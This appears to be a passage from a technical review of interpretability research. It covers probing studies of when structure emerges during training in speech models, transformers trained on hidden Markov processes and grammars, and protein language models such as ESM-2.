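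In the one speech model the researchers followed for all three features, the vowel score rose first, then the meaning score, then the syntax score. If the meaning score mostly reflects sound, the results show only that vowels come before syntax, and the researchers accept that the order of meaning and syntax is unresolved. The timing is also unclear. They report that vowels emerge at about 90,000 steps, and also describe a roughly tenfold increase in data between stages. A tenfold increase from 90,000 steps would exceed even their longest run, which ended at 400,000 steps, so the two figures must refer to different points on the curve.

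### Spoken Dutch and the non-speech baseline

De Heer Kloots and colleagues used a model trained on other sounds to help date when each level of structure appeared during training. They trained six models on 831 hours of Dutch conversation, news and audiobooks, and tested them on audiobooks by a single reader so that differences between voices could not affect the results. They looked for nine levels of structure, which were acoustic features, speech sounds, types of syllable, syllables, word forms, word meaning, homophones, part of speech and dependency trees.

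The models produce one vector for every 20 milliseconds of audio. The researchers ran the whole passage through the model before applying span pooling to each sound, syllable or word, so the pooled vectors can reflect the surrounding sentence.

The non-speech baseline is a Wav2Vec 2.0 model trained on 900 hours of acoustic scenes for 100,000 steps. Unlike an untrained network, it also accounts for what a network gains from learning about sound in general, such as how to separate pitch from loudness. Only the part of a score above this baseline needs to be explained in terms of speech.

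Most linguistic scores crossed at around step 10,000, but part of speech crossed at about step 25,000 and dependency structure at about 50,000. The trees recovered from the baseline were closer to a simple chain of neighbours than to the true parse, whereas those from every speech model eventually became closer to the true parse.

The part-of-speech test is unusually strict because no word form appears in both the training and the test data, so the probe can't succeed by memorising a label for each word. The test covers 200 word forms in four categories but has only 600 recordings, which limits how precisely the crossing at step 25,000 can be dated.

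Orhan and colleagues, who used control models from the same release, estimate that about 8% of the baseline's environmental recordings contain speech. If this speech raised the baseline's scores, the Dutch models passed it later than they would have passed a baseline trained on no speech. The baseline was also trained with the Wav2Vec 2.0 method, so if it is compared with a model trained by another method, the two differ in both training data and training method.

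The relative order of the curves was generally the same in both runs of each training method. Most scores plateaued before step 100,000. When the researchers continued training to step 200,000, only the dependency score improved consistently. As in MultiBERTs, the features that depend on several words kept developing after the others had settled.

### How the training objective changes the order

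The six Dutch models cover three training methods. Wav2Vec 2.0 is trained to pick the correct sound for a masked stretch of audio from a set that includes wrong ones. HuBERT, another speech model, is trained to predict a label for the masked stretch. In its first iteration, the labels come from grouping similar acoustic features. In the second, they come from grouping the hidden states in the sixth layer of a finished first-iteration model.

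Wav2Vec 2.0 and first-iteration HuBERT developed in a similar order, with acoustic features first, then sounds, syllables and words, then part of speech and trees. In second-iteration HuBERT, the curves for these features rose much closer together. The difference has to come from the labels themselves rather than from predicting labels, which both iterations of HuBERT do. The second iteration's labels already leave out much of the acoustic detail.

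Part of speech and dependency structure were no easier to decode from the first-iteration layer that supplied the labels than from the non-speech baseline. Yet the second iteration's best scores beat the first's on every measure except acoustics. Better targets apparently helped the model learn structure that the targets themselves barely contained. The usual order also depends partly on the training task, since the same audio and nearly the same network can produce a different order.

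### Where the orders agree and disagree

The best-supported ordering is that part of speech emerges during training before the links between words. This order appears in five runs of a text model, where both scores are F1 from the same kind of probe. It also appears in the Dutch speech models, where one score measures clustering and the other counts correct links. The tasks themselves may partly explain the order, because a word's link depends on at least one other word, while its part of speech often depends on the word alone.

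Part of speech is among the first features to level off in MultiBERTs, which are text models, and among the last in the Dutch speech models. A probe on a text model can start from each token's own vector, whereas a speech model receives only sound and must first develop consistent vectors for words. Unlike the MultiBERTs study, the Dutch study also tested its probes only on new word forms. A text study with the same split would probably show a lower starting score and a later onset.

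The thresholds also explain why grammar took up to 200,000 steps in RoBERTa but part of speech took only about 10,000 in MultiBERTs. The two models process similar amounts of text per step, so batch size isn't the reason. Liu and colleagues counted the steps RoBERTa took to reach 97% of its maximum average score. That average included names and links between words, which MultiBERTs also learn slowly. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues used 90%, for part of speech alone. As a curve flattens, the last few percentage points can easily take more steps than all the earlier ones.

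The results differ more seriously on topic, which came last in the recurrent model and joint first in MultiBERTs. Saphra and Lopez trained their model on stretches of 35 tokens, so tracking the topic of a whole article would have helped it little, whereas a MultiBERTs model can attend to the entire passage. The labels also differ. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues used posts from 20 discussion groups, where a single word like "hockey" can reveal the topic. Their topic probe came to rely on the lower layers, which fits this explanation.

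The evidence is too weak to show where word meaning falls in the order of learning. In some of the Dutch models, the scores for meaning and homophones neared their maximum before the word-form score did, although a model would seem to need the form first. De Heer Kloots and colleagues warn that the meaning and homophone scores may partly reflect form. Many of their homophone pairs are the present and past tense of one verb, so context and grammar could separate them without any knowledge of what the verb means. The word-form score is a silhouette score, which can keep rising after the forms become separable.

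### The comparison with children

Orhan and colleagues compare their speech model with infants, who learn to distinguish speech sounds in their first year and only later produce and understand complex sentences. The model resembles infants only in learning sounds before syntax, and almost any learner that starts from audio and needs words to build sentences would learn in that order.

They also report that their models needed 100 to 10,000 times as much language as children do. The model needed about a billion words to learn vowel structure, while a child hears roughly ten million words in a year. But those billion words came from repeating about 900 hours of recordings, or some eight million words at 150 words a minute, more than a hundred times. The amount of distinct speech was therefore close to what a child hears in a year.

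Nobody has shown that the speech models need word forms before they can acquire syntax. De Heer Kloots and colleagues propose testing this by suppressing information about word form during training and seeing whether syntax still emerges.

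## Tests on artificial sequences whose structure is known exactly

Labels for natural text and speech come from people or tagging programs, which make mistakes, and nobody knows how well a perfect model would predict the next word. Researchers avoid both problems by writing the program that generates the training data. They know the hidden structure behind every symbol and can calculate the best possible prediction at each point, so a probe has an exact target. They can also work out what the model's hidden states would contain if it relied on some simpler method, and check for that.

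### Belief states

The usual generator is a hidden Markov model, a process with a few states. At each step it emits a symbol and either moves to another state or stays where it is, with fixed probabilities that depend only on its current state. The states are hidden because the sequence contains only the symbols.

The best-studied example is Mess3, which has three states and the symbols A, B and C. In its standard version, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.90 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. It then emits the symbol for the resulting state with probability 0.85 and each other symbol with probability 0.075.

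A belief state is the list of probabilities that an ideal observer, who knows how the process works, gives to the hidden states after reading the symbols so far. Write it as a row of numbers *η*. When the symbol *x* arrives, Bayes' rule gives the new belief

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

where entry (*i*, *j*) of the matrix *T*⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability of moving from state *i* to state *j* and emitting *x*, and **1** is a column of ones.

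Before any symbol, each state of Mess3 has probability 1/3. An A changes the belief to (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). Suppose the next symbol is B:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief after A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| After the process moves | 0.7725 | 0.1138 | 0.1138 |
| Multiplied by the chance of emitting B | 0.0579 | 0.0967 | 0.0085 |
| Divided by the total, 0.1632 | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |

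State 2 is now the most likely, but the earlier A still affects the probabilities. The total in the last row, 0.1632, is the probability the observer assigned to B before seeing it.

Each belief is a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one state. Each letter maps the whole set of reachable points onto a distorted copy nearer to that letter's corner. The set therefore consists of three distorted copies of itself, which makes it a fractal.

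### The fractal in the hidden states

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues tested whether this pattern appears inside a model trained only to predict the next symbol. They trained a four-layer transformer with 64-dimensional hidden states for a million steps on Mess3 sequences of ten symbols. They then used linear regression to predict the exact belief states from the last layer's hidden states. The predicted points reproduced the fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004.

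They repeated the regression at earlier checkpoints. The pattern sharpened gradually, and the regression error fell along with the model's prediction loss, so the architecture alone doesn't produce the fine detail.

Two other controls tested the probe itself. Fitting the regression on 20% of the contexts and testing it on the rest hardly changed the error. Shuffling the belief states among the contexts made the regression map every point to the middle of the triangle. Both controls were easy to pass, because a probe with 195 parameters can memorise little about the 88,572 possible contexts of up to ten symbols.

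The idea that a network's state comes to carry beliefs predates the 2024 study. *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (2022) trained recurrent networks to choose actions in environments they could only partly observe. The mutual information between hidden states and beliefs rose throughout training, even on histories produced by random actions. The 2024 study also predicted the exact shape that a linear map should find.

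### Next-token probabilities as a rival explanation

A model trained to predict the next symbol must somehow represent the probabilities of the possible next symbols. In Mess3, these contain the same information as the belief state, in nearly the same form. If *η_k* is the belief in state *k*, the process will be in that state after its next move with probability 0.05 + 0.85*η_k*. The probability that the next symbol is the letter of state *k* is then

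$$p_k = 0.075 + 0.775\,(0.05 + 0.85\,\eta_k) = 0.11375 + 0.65875\,\eta_k$$

Subtracting 0.11375 from *p_k* and dividing by 0.65875 gives *η_k*, so a linear probe that reads one reads the other equally well. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, point out that linear probing cannot show whether a model represents beliefs or next-token probabilities in this process. The fractal would also appear in a model that stored only its predictions, as long as it stored them linearly. The fall in probe error over training could likewise reflect only better predictions.

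The map from beliefs to next-token probabilities is linear in every hidden Markov model, but it can't always be reversed. Shai and colleagues included a process where it can't, called Random–Random–XOR, which repeatedly emits two random bits and then a third bit that is 1 only if the first two differ. An observer waiting for the first random bit and one waiting for the second both assign a 50% probability to a 1, but they have different beliefs about what comes after.

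This process has 36 belief states, many of which share the same next-bit prediction. A linear probe could decode the belief states well from the concatenated hidden states of all layers, but not from any single layer. Distances between the decoded beliefs matched distances between the true beliefs with an *R*² of 0.95, but matched distances between next-bit predictions with an *R*² of only 0.31. The model therefore kept distinctions between belief states that are not needed to predict the next bit.

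A probe on all layers has several times as many inputs as a probe on one layer, so it can compute more of the beliefs itself. But the probe's error on this process fell as the model's predictions improved, and a probe working from the raw bits would not explain that. Good prediction does not guarantee that a model represents the beliefs linearly, since Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-set weights that solves the task perfectly without doing so.

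Another rival explanation is that the model predicts fairly well from the last few symbols without tracking the hidden state. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) tested this in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, using a process called Bloch Walk. A single quantum bit could generate its sequences, but an ordinary hidden Markov model would need infinitely many states. The exact beliefs lie on a flat disc. The rival probe target was the beliefs of an observer who remembers only the last three symbols.

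They refitted the regression at each epoch and divided its error by the error on an untrained network. In both a transformer and an LSTM (a type of recurrent network), the error for the exact beliefs fell by more than 80% in the first 20 to 40 epochs. The fit to the short-memory beliefs stayed poor throughout. The comparison somewhat favours the exact beliefs, because the short-memory target has as many dimensions as the hidden states, which alone makes it harder to fit.

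### Longer training

A million training steps is too few to see where the probe error ends up. Farrugia-Roberts (2026), in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, trained 16 copies of a small transformer on Mess3 for ten million steps each, with different random seeds. After a short initial phase, both the prediction loss (measured as the excess over the best possible loss) and the probe error fell smoothly, each roughly as a power law in the number of steps. This shared decline is to be expected, because beliefs and next-token probabilities are linearly equivalent in Mess3.

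One more run lasted 100 million steps. Its probe error fell for about the first 30 million, then rose and appeared to level off. Farrugia-Roberts suggests that a transformer of limited size can't compute the exact beliefs, so its hidden states approach a nearby arrangement instead. Suppose the hidden states encode a number that starts at 1 and slowly approaches −0.1, while the exact belief is 0. The probe error shrinks until the number reaches 0, then grows towards a constant. A fitted version of this toy model did not match the curve quantitatively, so the explanation is tentative. But the toy model shows how probe error can rise late in training without the model losing anything it has learned.

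Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, give a reason to expect such a mismatch. The exact update processes symbols one at a time, but attention combines them in parallel. They found that attention heads carry out a partial, parallel version of the update. Adding this restriction to the equations let them predict the resulting attention patterns and geometry.

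### Several processes at once

Natural data presumably has many hidden variables. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) ran five independent processes side by side, three Mess3 and two Bloch Walk. They gave each of the 432 combinations of outputs its own arbitrary token, so nothing in a token showed that it had five parts.

A model could store one joint belief about all five processes, which takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, or five separate beliefs of two dimensions each, which take 10 in total. A regression recovered the belief about each process, but it would have succeeded in either case, because the belief about one process is a linear function of the joint belief.

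They therefore counted how many dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the hidden states, which requires no labels. The count fell from about 100 before training to 11 at the end. By this measure, separate beliefs about the processes would need 10 dimensions, and a joint belief would need 135. The two main dimensions for each process also became nearly perpendicular to those for the other processes over training.

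The next experiment replaced some tokens with random ones. An observer can't tell which tokens are random, so the beliefs about the five processes become correlated, and storing them separately loses information. The models still compressed their hidden states to about ten dimensions within a few hundred steps. They expanded into more dimensions only later, and mainly when there was a lot of noise. Shai and colleagues (2026) interpret this as a preference for storing the beliefs separately. The early compression could also occur because predicting each process separately reduces the loss fastest, while modeling the correlations between them reduces it only slightly.

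The study shares a limitation with the original Mess3 experiment. In each of the five processes, beliefs correspond one-to-one with next-output probabilities, so the result describes how the model arranges predictive information but can't show that the model stores the beliefs themselves.

### Language models reading an unfamiliar process

Balcells and colleagues applied the test to six open language models with about 2 to 9 billion parameters. Each prompt was a string of 20,000 letters generated by one hidden Markov model, and the language model had to infer the process from the prompt, without having been trained on it by the researchers. They used 40 processes, ten from each of four families: Mess3 and three they designed for the study, called Arch, Wing and Strata.

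Wing illustrates why the new families were needed. It emits 0s and 1s. In its main version, states 1 and 3 both emit a 0 with probability 0.01, and state 2 does so with probability 0.397. The probability that the next symbol is 0 is therefore

$$p(0) = 0.01 + 0.387\,\eta_2$$

The probability that the next token is 0 depends only on the probability an observer assigns to hidden state 2. Two observers who assign probabilities (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) to the three states therefore both give a 0 a probability of 4.9%. But when a 0 is emitted, the process moves from state 1 to state 2, or from state 3 to state 1, so after a 0 the first observer would give a second 0 a probability of 39% and the other 33%. A model that stored only its next-token probabilities could not distinguish these two beliefs before the first 0.

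Predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off, so the researchers probed the last 5,000 positions. For each prompt and layer, they fitted a new linear probe on 1,000 of these positions and tested it on the other 4,000. In the best layer, *R*² was between 0.83 and 0.99 for every combination of process and language model. Shuffled beliefs gave scores close to zero. Testing on a separate stretch or prompt, instead of randomly chosen positions, gave similar results except in some versions of Arch.

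To test the rival explanation, they fitted one regression from the true next-token probabilities to the beliefs and another from the logarithms of those probabilities. For Wing and Strata, the hidden states predicted the beliefs better than either the probabilities or their logarithms did. For Arch, the hidden states did better than the probabilities in only about half of the versions. For Mess3, the hidden states could not do better because the probabilities predict the beliefs perfectly.

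They also report that this advantage closely followed the one theory predicts, with correlations of 0.85 to 1.00 in most cases. Much of that agreement is automatic, because the measured advantage is the hidden states' *R*² minus the next-token *R*², and the theoretical one is 1 minus the same next-token *R*². If the hidden states' *R*² were 0.9 everywhere, the correlation would be exactly 1. The useful evidence is that the hidden states' *R*² stayed high where the next-token *R*² was low.

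In another check, the researchers prompted the models with letters that were independent of earlier ones or depended only on the letter before. They then tried to decode the belief that the last *k* letters would imply under the full process. The scores were surprisingly high in every family except Arch. Tracking the full process would not have helped the models predict these letters, so the probe must have computed part of the answer from recent letters retained in the hidden states. In most versions, prompts from the real process scored higher still, and only that difference is evidence of belief tracking.

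The study selected processes that language models were likely to predict well, so its results don't show how common such tracking is. It also tested only finished models. Probes recovered a coarser pattern from early positions in the prompt than from late ones, but this change occurred across the prompt, with the weights fixed, rather than over training.

### Grammars with fixed and varying trees

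Context-free grammars, unlike hidden Markov models, produce sentences with phrases. A grammar builds each sentence by repeatedly replacing a symbol with a short sequence of other symbols, so every sentence has a tree structure. Allen-Zhu and Li's *Physics of Language Models* (2023) trained transformers on such grammars and found that linear probes on the last layer could recover the boundaries between phrases and the hidden symbols above each token in the tree. It probed the models after training, with probes that combined the hidden states of many positions. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (2026) proves that transformers with suitable weights can represent this kind of structure in a few dimensions, but does not establish how training would find those weights.

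*Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models* (Parley, 2026) follows a transformer language model through training on sentences from an artificial grammar. The grammar has three levels of rules, with eight symbols at each level. Each symbol can become any of 2 pairs or 16 triples, which are drawn at random when the grammar is set up. Sentences have 8 to 27 tokens, and the model predicts the last token.

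Some models trained on sentences in which every symbol became a triple, so the tree always had the same shape. Others trained on sentences with varying trees, in which each symbol was equally likely to become a pair or a triple. Parley tested both groups on sentences with the all-triple tree, which occurs in only one in 8,192 of the varying-tree sentences.

When the tree varies, the reader has to work out which tokens belong together. The best possible method is the inside–outside algorithm. Its inside pass works upwards from the tokens and calculates how likely each hidden symbol is to produce each stretch of the sentence. Many of these pairings of symbol and stretch are accidental, so the outside pass works back down from the top and uses the rest of the sentence to discard those that don't fit.

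The loss on varying trees fell in steps separated by plateaus, and Parley's formulas predict the loss at each plateau. Guessing uniformly among eight tokens would give a loss of 2.08.

| Stage | Checkpoint probed | Predicted loss | Hidden symbol the stage depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Step 1,024 | 1.21 | None |
| 1b | Step 16,384 | 0.69 | The parent of tokens 22–24 |
| 2 | Step 262,144 | 0.35 | The parent of tokens 19–21 |
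| 3 | Step 2,097,152 | 0.26 | The symbol above tokens 1–9 |

In stage 1a, the model uses only the two tokens before the missing one, so it can't distinguish a triple formed by all three tokens from a pair formed by the last two. The formula for its loss is ln 2 + 0.75 ln 2, where the second term is the extra loss from this ambiguity. If the model detects that the three tokens before these form a triple, then these three almost certainly do too, and the second term disappears.

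Parley fitted a linear probe for each of the three hidden symbols at every layer of the four checkpoints, using the hidden state at the last token below the symbol. The symbols became decodable in the order the stages require. Because the grammar's rules are random, a single token carries little information about the symbol above it, so the probe could rely less on token identity than a part-of-speech probe can in English.

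The four checkpoints are too far apart to show whether a symbol became readable before or after the loss fell, since each is 8 or 16 times as far into training as the one before it.

The pattern across layers differed between the two kinds of training. With fixed trees and a three-layer model, a probe could read the best prediction for one level of rules after layer 1, two levels after layer 2 and three after layer 3. With varying trees, Parley used models of 6 and 12 layers. In both, a probe could read the symbol above tokens 1–9 from about the middle layer onwards, and the prediction of the last token kept improving through the second half of the layers. This is consistent with an inside pass in the first half of the network and an outside pass in the second. Early in training, when the model used only the nearest tokens, the prediction stopped improving after a few layers.

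Three-layer models never reached the final stage on varying trees, even when Parley made them wider and trained them for around ten million steps. This supports the view that varying trees require extra computation. The probes show that the intermediate results are present where the algorithm would need them, but a different procedure could produce the same results.

When the data's generator is known, researchers can also identify stages of learning without a probe. In *Understanding the Staged Dynamics of Transformers in Learning Latent Structure*, Saha, Aminmansour and Fyshe (2025) trained a small transformer on a puzzle in which potions transform stones. They split its accuracy into three factors: choosing a stone that occurs in the current puzzle, choosing from the correct half of the puzzle, and choosing the right stone within that half. The model learned to pick from the current puzzle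 first and from the correct half last. This method shows when each ability appears in the model's output, but not when the underlying information becomes decodable from its activations.

### A hidden variable planted in ordinary-looking text

Shai and colleagues used processes with three to five states and two or three symbols. They point out that the beliefs needed for natural language would have more dimensions than a model's hidden states, so the model could hold them only in compressed form. Nobody can compute the exact beliefs for English, so the method loses its main advantage there.

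Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, kept an exact target by adding one known variable to otherwise uncontrolled text. A two-billion-parameter teacher language model wrote 400,000 short documents. At each token, Jerpelea pushed the model's hidden states in one of eight unrelated directions. The direction stayed the same from one token to the next with probability 0.95 and otherwise switched to one of its two neighbours on a ring, so it lasted about 20 tokens on average. The documents read like slightly odd web text.

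Jerpelea could calculate the ideal observer's belief about the active direction with the same Bayesian update as for Mess3, replacing the fixed table of emission probabilities with the teacher's probabilities for each word under each of the eight directions. This is exact only if the pushes don't affect the teacher's memory of earlier tokens, so Jerpelea rebuilt that memory from the plain text at every step.

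A new model with 110 million parameters, the student, then trained on the documents alone. A linear probe on its best layer predicted the ideal observer's beliefs with an *R*² of 0.49. The probe's top-ranked direction was the active one for 57.7% of tokens, compared with 76.2% for the ideal observer, which has the teacher's exact probabilities.

Two control students help explain the *R*² of 0.49. One trained on text that the teacher wrote without any pushes, and its *R*² was low. The other trained on text with the same eight directions, but each switch could lead to any of the other seven. It reached 0.41 on the ring documents. Most of the score therefore comes from recognising which direction is affecting the recent words, and knowledge of the ring adds at most 0.08. Jerpelea describes only one student of each kind, so part of that gap could be chance. However, the gap vanished before a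 document's first switch, where knowing the ring gives no advantage, as expected if the explanation is right.

The student's arrangement of the eight directions gives stronger evidence that it learned the ring. Jerpelea averaged the student's hidden states over all the tokens written under each direction, and the eight averages formed a ring in the correct order. This could have been an artefact, because hidden states just after a switch still reflect the previous direction, which is always a neighbour. When Jerpelea used only the tokens before each document's first switch, the ring disappeared from the two main dimensions of variation. A search for a circle in any plane still found one, which explained 38% of the variance between the averages. Of the 2,520 possible orders around a circle, the true order fitted best. In both control students, the true order ranked about average.

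The drop from an *R*² of 0.83 or more on strings of letters to 0.49 here doesn't show that models track beliefs less well in natural text. Each word carries very little evidence about the planted variable, which also competes with everything else that helps to predict English. Tracking it could still improve the student's predictions, since Jerpelea had made sure that the pushes changed the teacher's choice of words. We don't yet know whether models track the variables that shape real text in the same way. We also don't know when such tracking appears in training, because Jerpelea probed only the finished students. Probing checkpoints saved while training another student would answer this for the planted variable, since the documents and the exact beliefs would stay the same.

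## Tests on proteins, DNA and molecules

Nobody knows the exact process that generates natural proteins, but laboratories can measure many of the structures that protein sequences encode. A protein is a chain of amino acids, also called residues, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. There are 20 common kinds of residue. Most protein models train only on the chains, written with one letter per residue, so labels from measured shapes come from outside the training data. DNA and small molecules offer similar targets for probing.

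| Structure | What it is | How researchers know it |
|---|---|---|
| Secondary structure | Whether a residue lies in a helix, a strand or a coil | A program, usually DSSP, assigns it from the measured 3D structure |
| Contact | Two residues close together in the folded protein, usually within 8 ångströms | Distances in the measured structure |
| Regulatory element | A short stretch of DNA that helps to control a gene | Experiments that alter or remove it |
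| Molecular substructure | A group of atoms, such as a ring or an acid group | Chemistry software finds it in the molecule's structure |

Most measured protein structures come from X-ray crystallography or cryo-electron microscopy, and the public Protein Data Bank collects them. Their quality varies, so researchers filter them. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), for example, keeps only structures with a resolution of 3 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) or better and at least 80% of the chain's backbone resolved.

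### Reading contacts from a protein model

Contact studies focus on contacts between residues at least 24 positions apart in the chain, because these reveal most about the overall fold. The oldest of the three methods below reads contacts from attention weights instead of hidden states. Each attention head in a transformer gives every pair of positions a weight, so for a protein of *L* residues it produces an *L* × *L* table, the same shape as a map of contacts.

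Rao, Meier and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Protein Language Models Are Unsupervised Structure Learners*, combined these tables with a logistic regression:

$$p(\text{contact}_{ij}) = \sigma\Big(\beta_0 + \sum_{l}\sum_{k} \beta_{kl}\, a_{ij}^{kl}\Big)$$

Here *a* is the weight between residues *i* and *j* at head *k* of layer *l*, after two corrections. One makes the table symmetric. The other, the average product correction, subtracts what the two residues' totals would predict, so that a residue with high weights everywhere does not appear to touch everything:

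$$a_{ij} \;-\; \frac{\big(\sum_{j'} a_{ij'}\big)\big(\sum_{i'} a_{i'j}\big)}{\sum_{i',j'} a_{i'j'}}$$

They fitted the regression on only 20 proteins, with a penalty that sets many of the *β*s to zero. On 14,842 other proteins, 53.3% of the top *L*/2 predictions from ESM-1b, a predecessor of ESM-2, were real contacts. Gremlin, a standard tool that fits a separate statistical model to each protein's known relatives, reached 52.2%. Fitting the regression on a single protein gave 50.6%, and a plain average of the ten most important heads gave 49.4%. The regression therefore helped mainly by identifying the right heads.

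The categorical Jacobian needs no measured structures at all. Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024), in *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, replace each residue with each of the 20 amino acids in turn and record how the model's output changes everywhere else:

$$J[i,a,j,b] = f(x^{\,i \to a})_{j,b} - f(x)_{j,b}$$

where *f*(*x*)_{j,b} is the model's score for amino acid *b* at position *j*. Each pair of positions gets a 20 × 20 block of changes. After centring, the square root of the sum of their squares, with the same average product correction, is the pair's contact score. Because the method depends on outputs, a good result shows that the model expresses contacts, whereas a probe on attention weights shows only that they are decodable.

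Thorstenson (2026), in *Protein contacts are already in the attention*, returned to attention with a simpler method. It ranks the heads by their precision on ten labelled proteins and averages the corrected tables of the ten best heads, without fitting any weights. This takes one pass through the model, while the Jacobian takes 19*L* + 1 passes, or 5,701 for a protein of 300 residues.

| Method | Model | Test proteins | Precision, top *L*/2 |
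|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on attention (Rao and colleagues) | ESM-1b | 14,842 | 53% |
| Regression on attention (Zhang and colleagues) | ESM-2, 3 billion parameters | 1,431 | 87% |
| Categorical Jacobian (Zhang and colleagues) | ESM-2, 3 billion | The same 1,431 | 80% |
| Linear model of each protein's relatives (Zhang and colleagues) | None | The same 1,431 | 67% |
| Categorical Jacobian (Thorstenson) | ESM-2, 650 million | 200 of the 1,431 | 73% |
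| Categorical Jacobian (Thorstenson) | ESM-2, 650 million | 29 recent ones | 37% |
| Average of ten heads (Thorstenson) | ESM-2, 650 million | The same 29 | 46% |

Figures from different studies aren't directly comparable. Zhang and colleagues counted residues up to 10 ångströms apart as contacts and chose proteins with more than 1,000 known relatives. Both choices probably raise precision.

The fall from 73% to 37% is more troubling. The 29 recent proteins became public after ESM-2's training data was collected, and they have no close relative in the database that data came from. Both methods' scores fell by 30 to 36 points. Thorstenson treats this fall as an upper limit on how much overlap with the training data raised the scores on older proteins, since the recent proteins may also be harder.

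Neither method works on every kind of model. On the causal protein model ProGen2-xlarge, averaging heads reached only 11% on the 200 older proteins, and a hidden-state version of the Jacobian reached 6%. *Detecting and quantifying overparametrization in RNA language models with REDIAL* reports that the categorical Jacobian is noisy for RNA models.

The single-pass method would need by far the least compute across a series of checkpoints. But the heads that encode the contacts may differ between checkpoints, so choosing the heads once could give a different curve from choosing them again at each checkpoint, as with frozen and refit probes.

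### Folding physics or stored statistics

A model could find contacts without having learned anything about folding. When a mutation changes one of two touching residues, the protein may work only if the other changes too, so over evolution the two positions vary together. Tools like Gremlin align the sequences of related proteins and find such pairs by fitting a Potts model, which gives each combination of two positions and two amino acids its own coupling strength. A protein language model might have learned general rules of folding, or it might have stored statistics like these in its weights.

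The best argument that language models have general knowledge is that they do well on proteins with few relatives to learn from. Rao and colleagues found that ESM-1b clearly beat Gremlin on these proteins. A language model uses the same weights for all protein families, so regularities learned from one family can help with another.

Zhang and colleagues argue that ESM-2 relies on stored statistics. Its accuracy depends strongly on how many similar sequences its training data contained, which would be odd if it had learned physics. They also tested 18 isoforms, which are protein variants, each missing part of a folded region. One variant of myoglobin lacks two helices, so it probably cannot keep its usual shape. Yet ESMFold, a structure predictor built on ESM-2, predicted that the remaining residues would keep almost exactly the shape they have in the full protein, leaving water-avoiding residues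 exposed. However, nobody has measured the isoforms' real shapes, and AlphaFold2, which takes related sequences as input, made the same error.

Their next experiment tested how much of a protein's sequence ESM-2 needs to predict a contact. They masked everything except two segments of 11 residues that touch in the folded protein, then unmasked more residues on the outer side of each. For segments more than 100 residues apart, ESM-2 recovered the contacts in half of the pairs with 30 extra residues on each segment. This was about 2.5 times as effective as unmasking residues at random. In one starch-binding protein, the predicted contact was absent with 13 extra residues on each side and fully present with 14.

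Such sudden recovery looks more like recognising a stored pattern than calculating forces. Zhang and colleagues conclude that ESM-2 stores statistics for pairs of short motifs, which different families can share. This would also explain why the model does well on proteins with few relatives. They accept that it may also store whole folds, but the experiment shows that it can predict a contact without the whole fold.

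Batra and Keluskar (2026), in *Protein Language Models Fail To Capture Contact Predictions Under Invariant Relabeling*, tested whether models compute contacts from covariation itself. They renamed the amino acids consistently throughout a family, for example changing every A to W and every W to K. Positions that varied together still do after the renaming. They prove that a Potts model fitted to the renamed sequences gives the same contacts.

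ESM-2 with 650 million parameters kept 1.5% of its own predicted contacts after random renaming of all 20 amino-acid letters, and 65.5% when letters changed places only within groups of chemically similar amino acids. On the protein ubiquitin, random renaming cut ESM-2's precision from 0.737 to 0.053, while the Potts model's precision stayed at 0.316. Swaps within groups harmed larger versions of ESM-2 less, but random renaming was about as harmful at every size.

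Batra and Keluskar argue that the results on renamed sequences can't be explained entirely by their difference from the training data, which could make any model fail. By their measure, sequences stopped becoming less familiar once six letters had changed, but the share of contacts kept continued to fall, from 35.4% at that point to 1.5%. They also changed the same 76 of 104 positions in cytochrome c in different ways, and found that swaps within chemical groups preserved 69.9% of the contacts while random substitutions preserved 1.3%.

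The test does little to distinguish stored statistics from learned physics. The Potts model is refitted to the renamed family, but ESM-2's weights stay fixed. If those weights store statistics about particular letters, as Zhang and colleagues propose, the renamed sequence will no longer match them, and ESM-2 should fail. A model that had learned physics should also change its predictions, because the renamed sequence describes a different molecule, which would probably not fold the same way. Tolerance of chemically similar swaps also fits both accounts, since related proteins often differ by such swaps.

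The renaming result is strong evidence only against the hypothesis that a model works out covariation afresh from its input, whatever the letters. That hypothesis was most plausible for MSA Transformer, which reads a set of aligned relatives as Gremlin does, but MSA Transformer kept only 14.7% of its contacts after random renaming. The isoform and masking experiments are more informative about whether a model relies on physics or stored statistics, and they favour stored statistics.

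### Which scores keep rising during training

Most studies of biological models test only finished ones, partly because few developers release checkpoints. *Feature Reuse and Scaling* (Li, Amini and colleagues, 2024) is an exception. Its 370 experiments varied the task, architecture, model size, layer and amount of training. The researchers fitted linear models to the hidden states of ESM models and of CARP, a family of convolutional networks trained to fill in masked residues. Only CARP had public checkpoints, four per model, taken after an eighth, a quarter, half and all of training.

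The table shows results for the last layer of the largest CARP model. "Shuffled" means a network with the trained weights in random order, which keeps their overall distribution but destroys what the network learned. The final column is the rank correlation across checkpoints between the score and how low the training loss was.

| Task | Raw letters | Untrained | Shuffled | Trained | Correlation |
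|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secondary structure | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Location in the cell | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Melting temperature | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Viability of virus mutants | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
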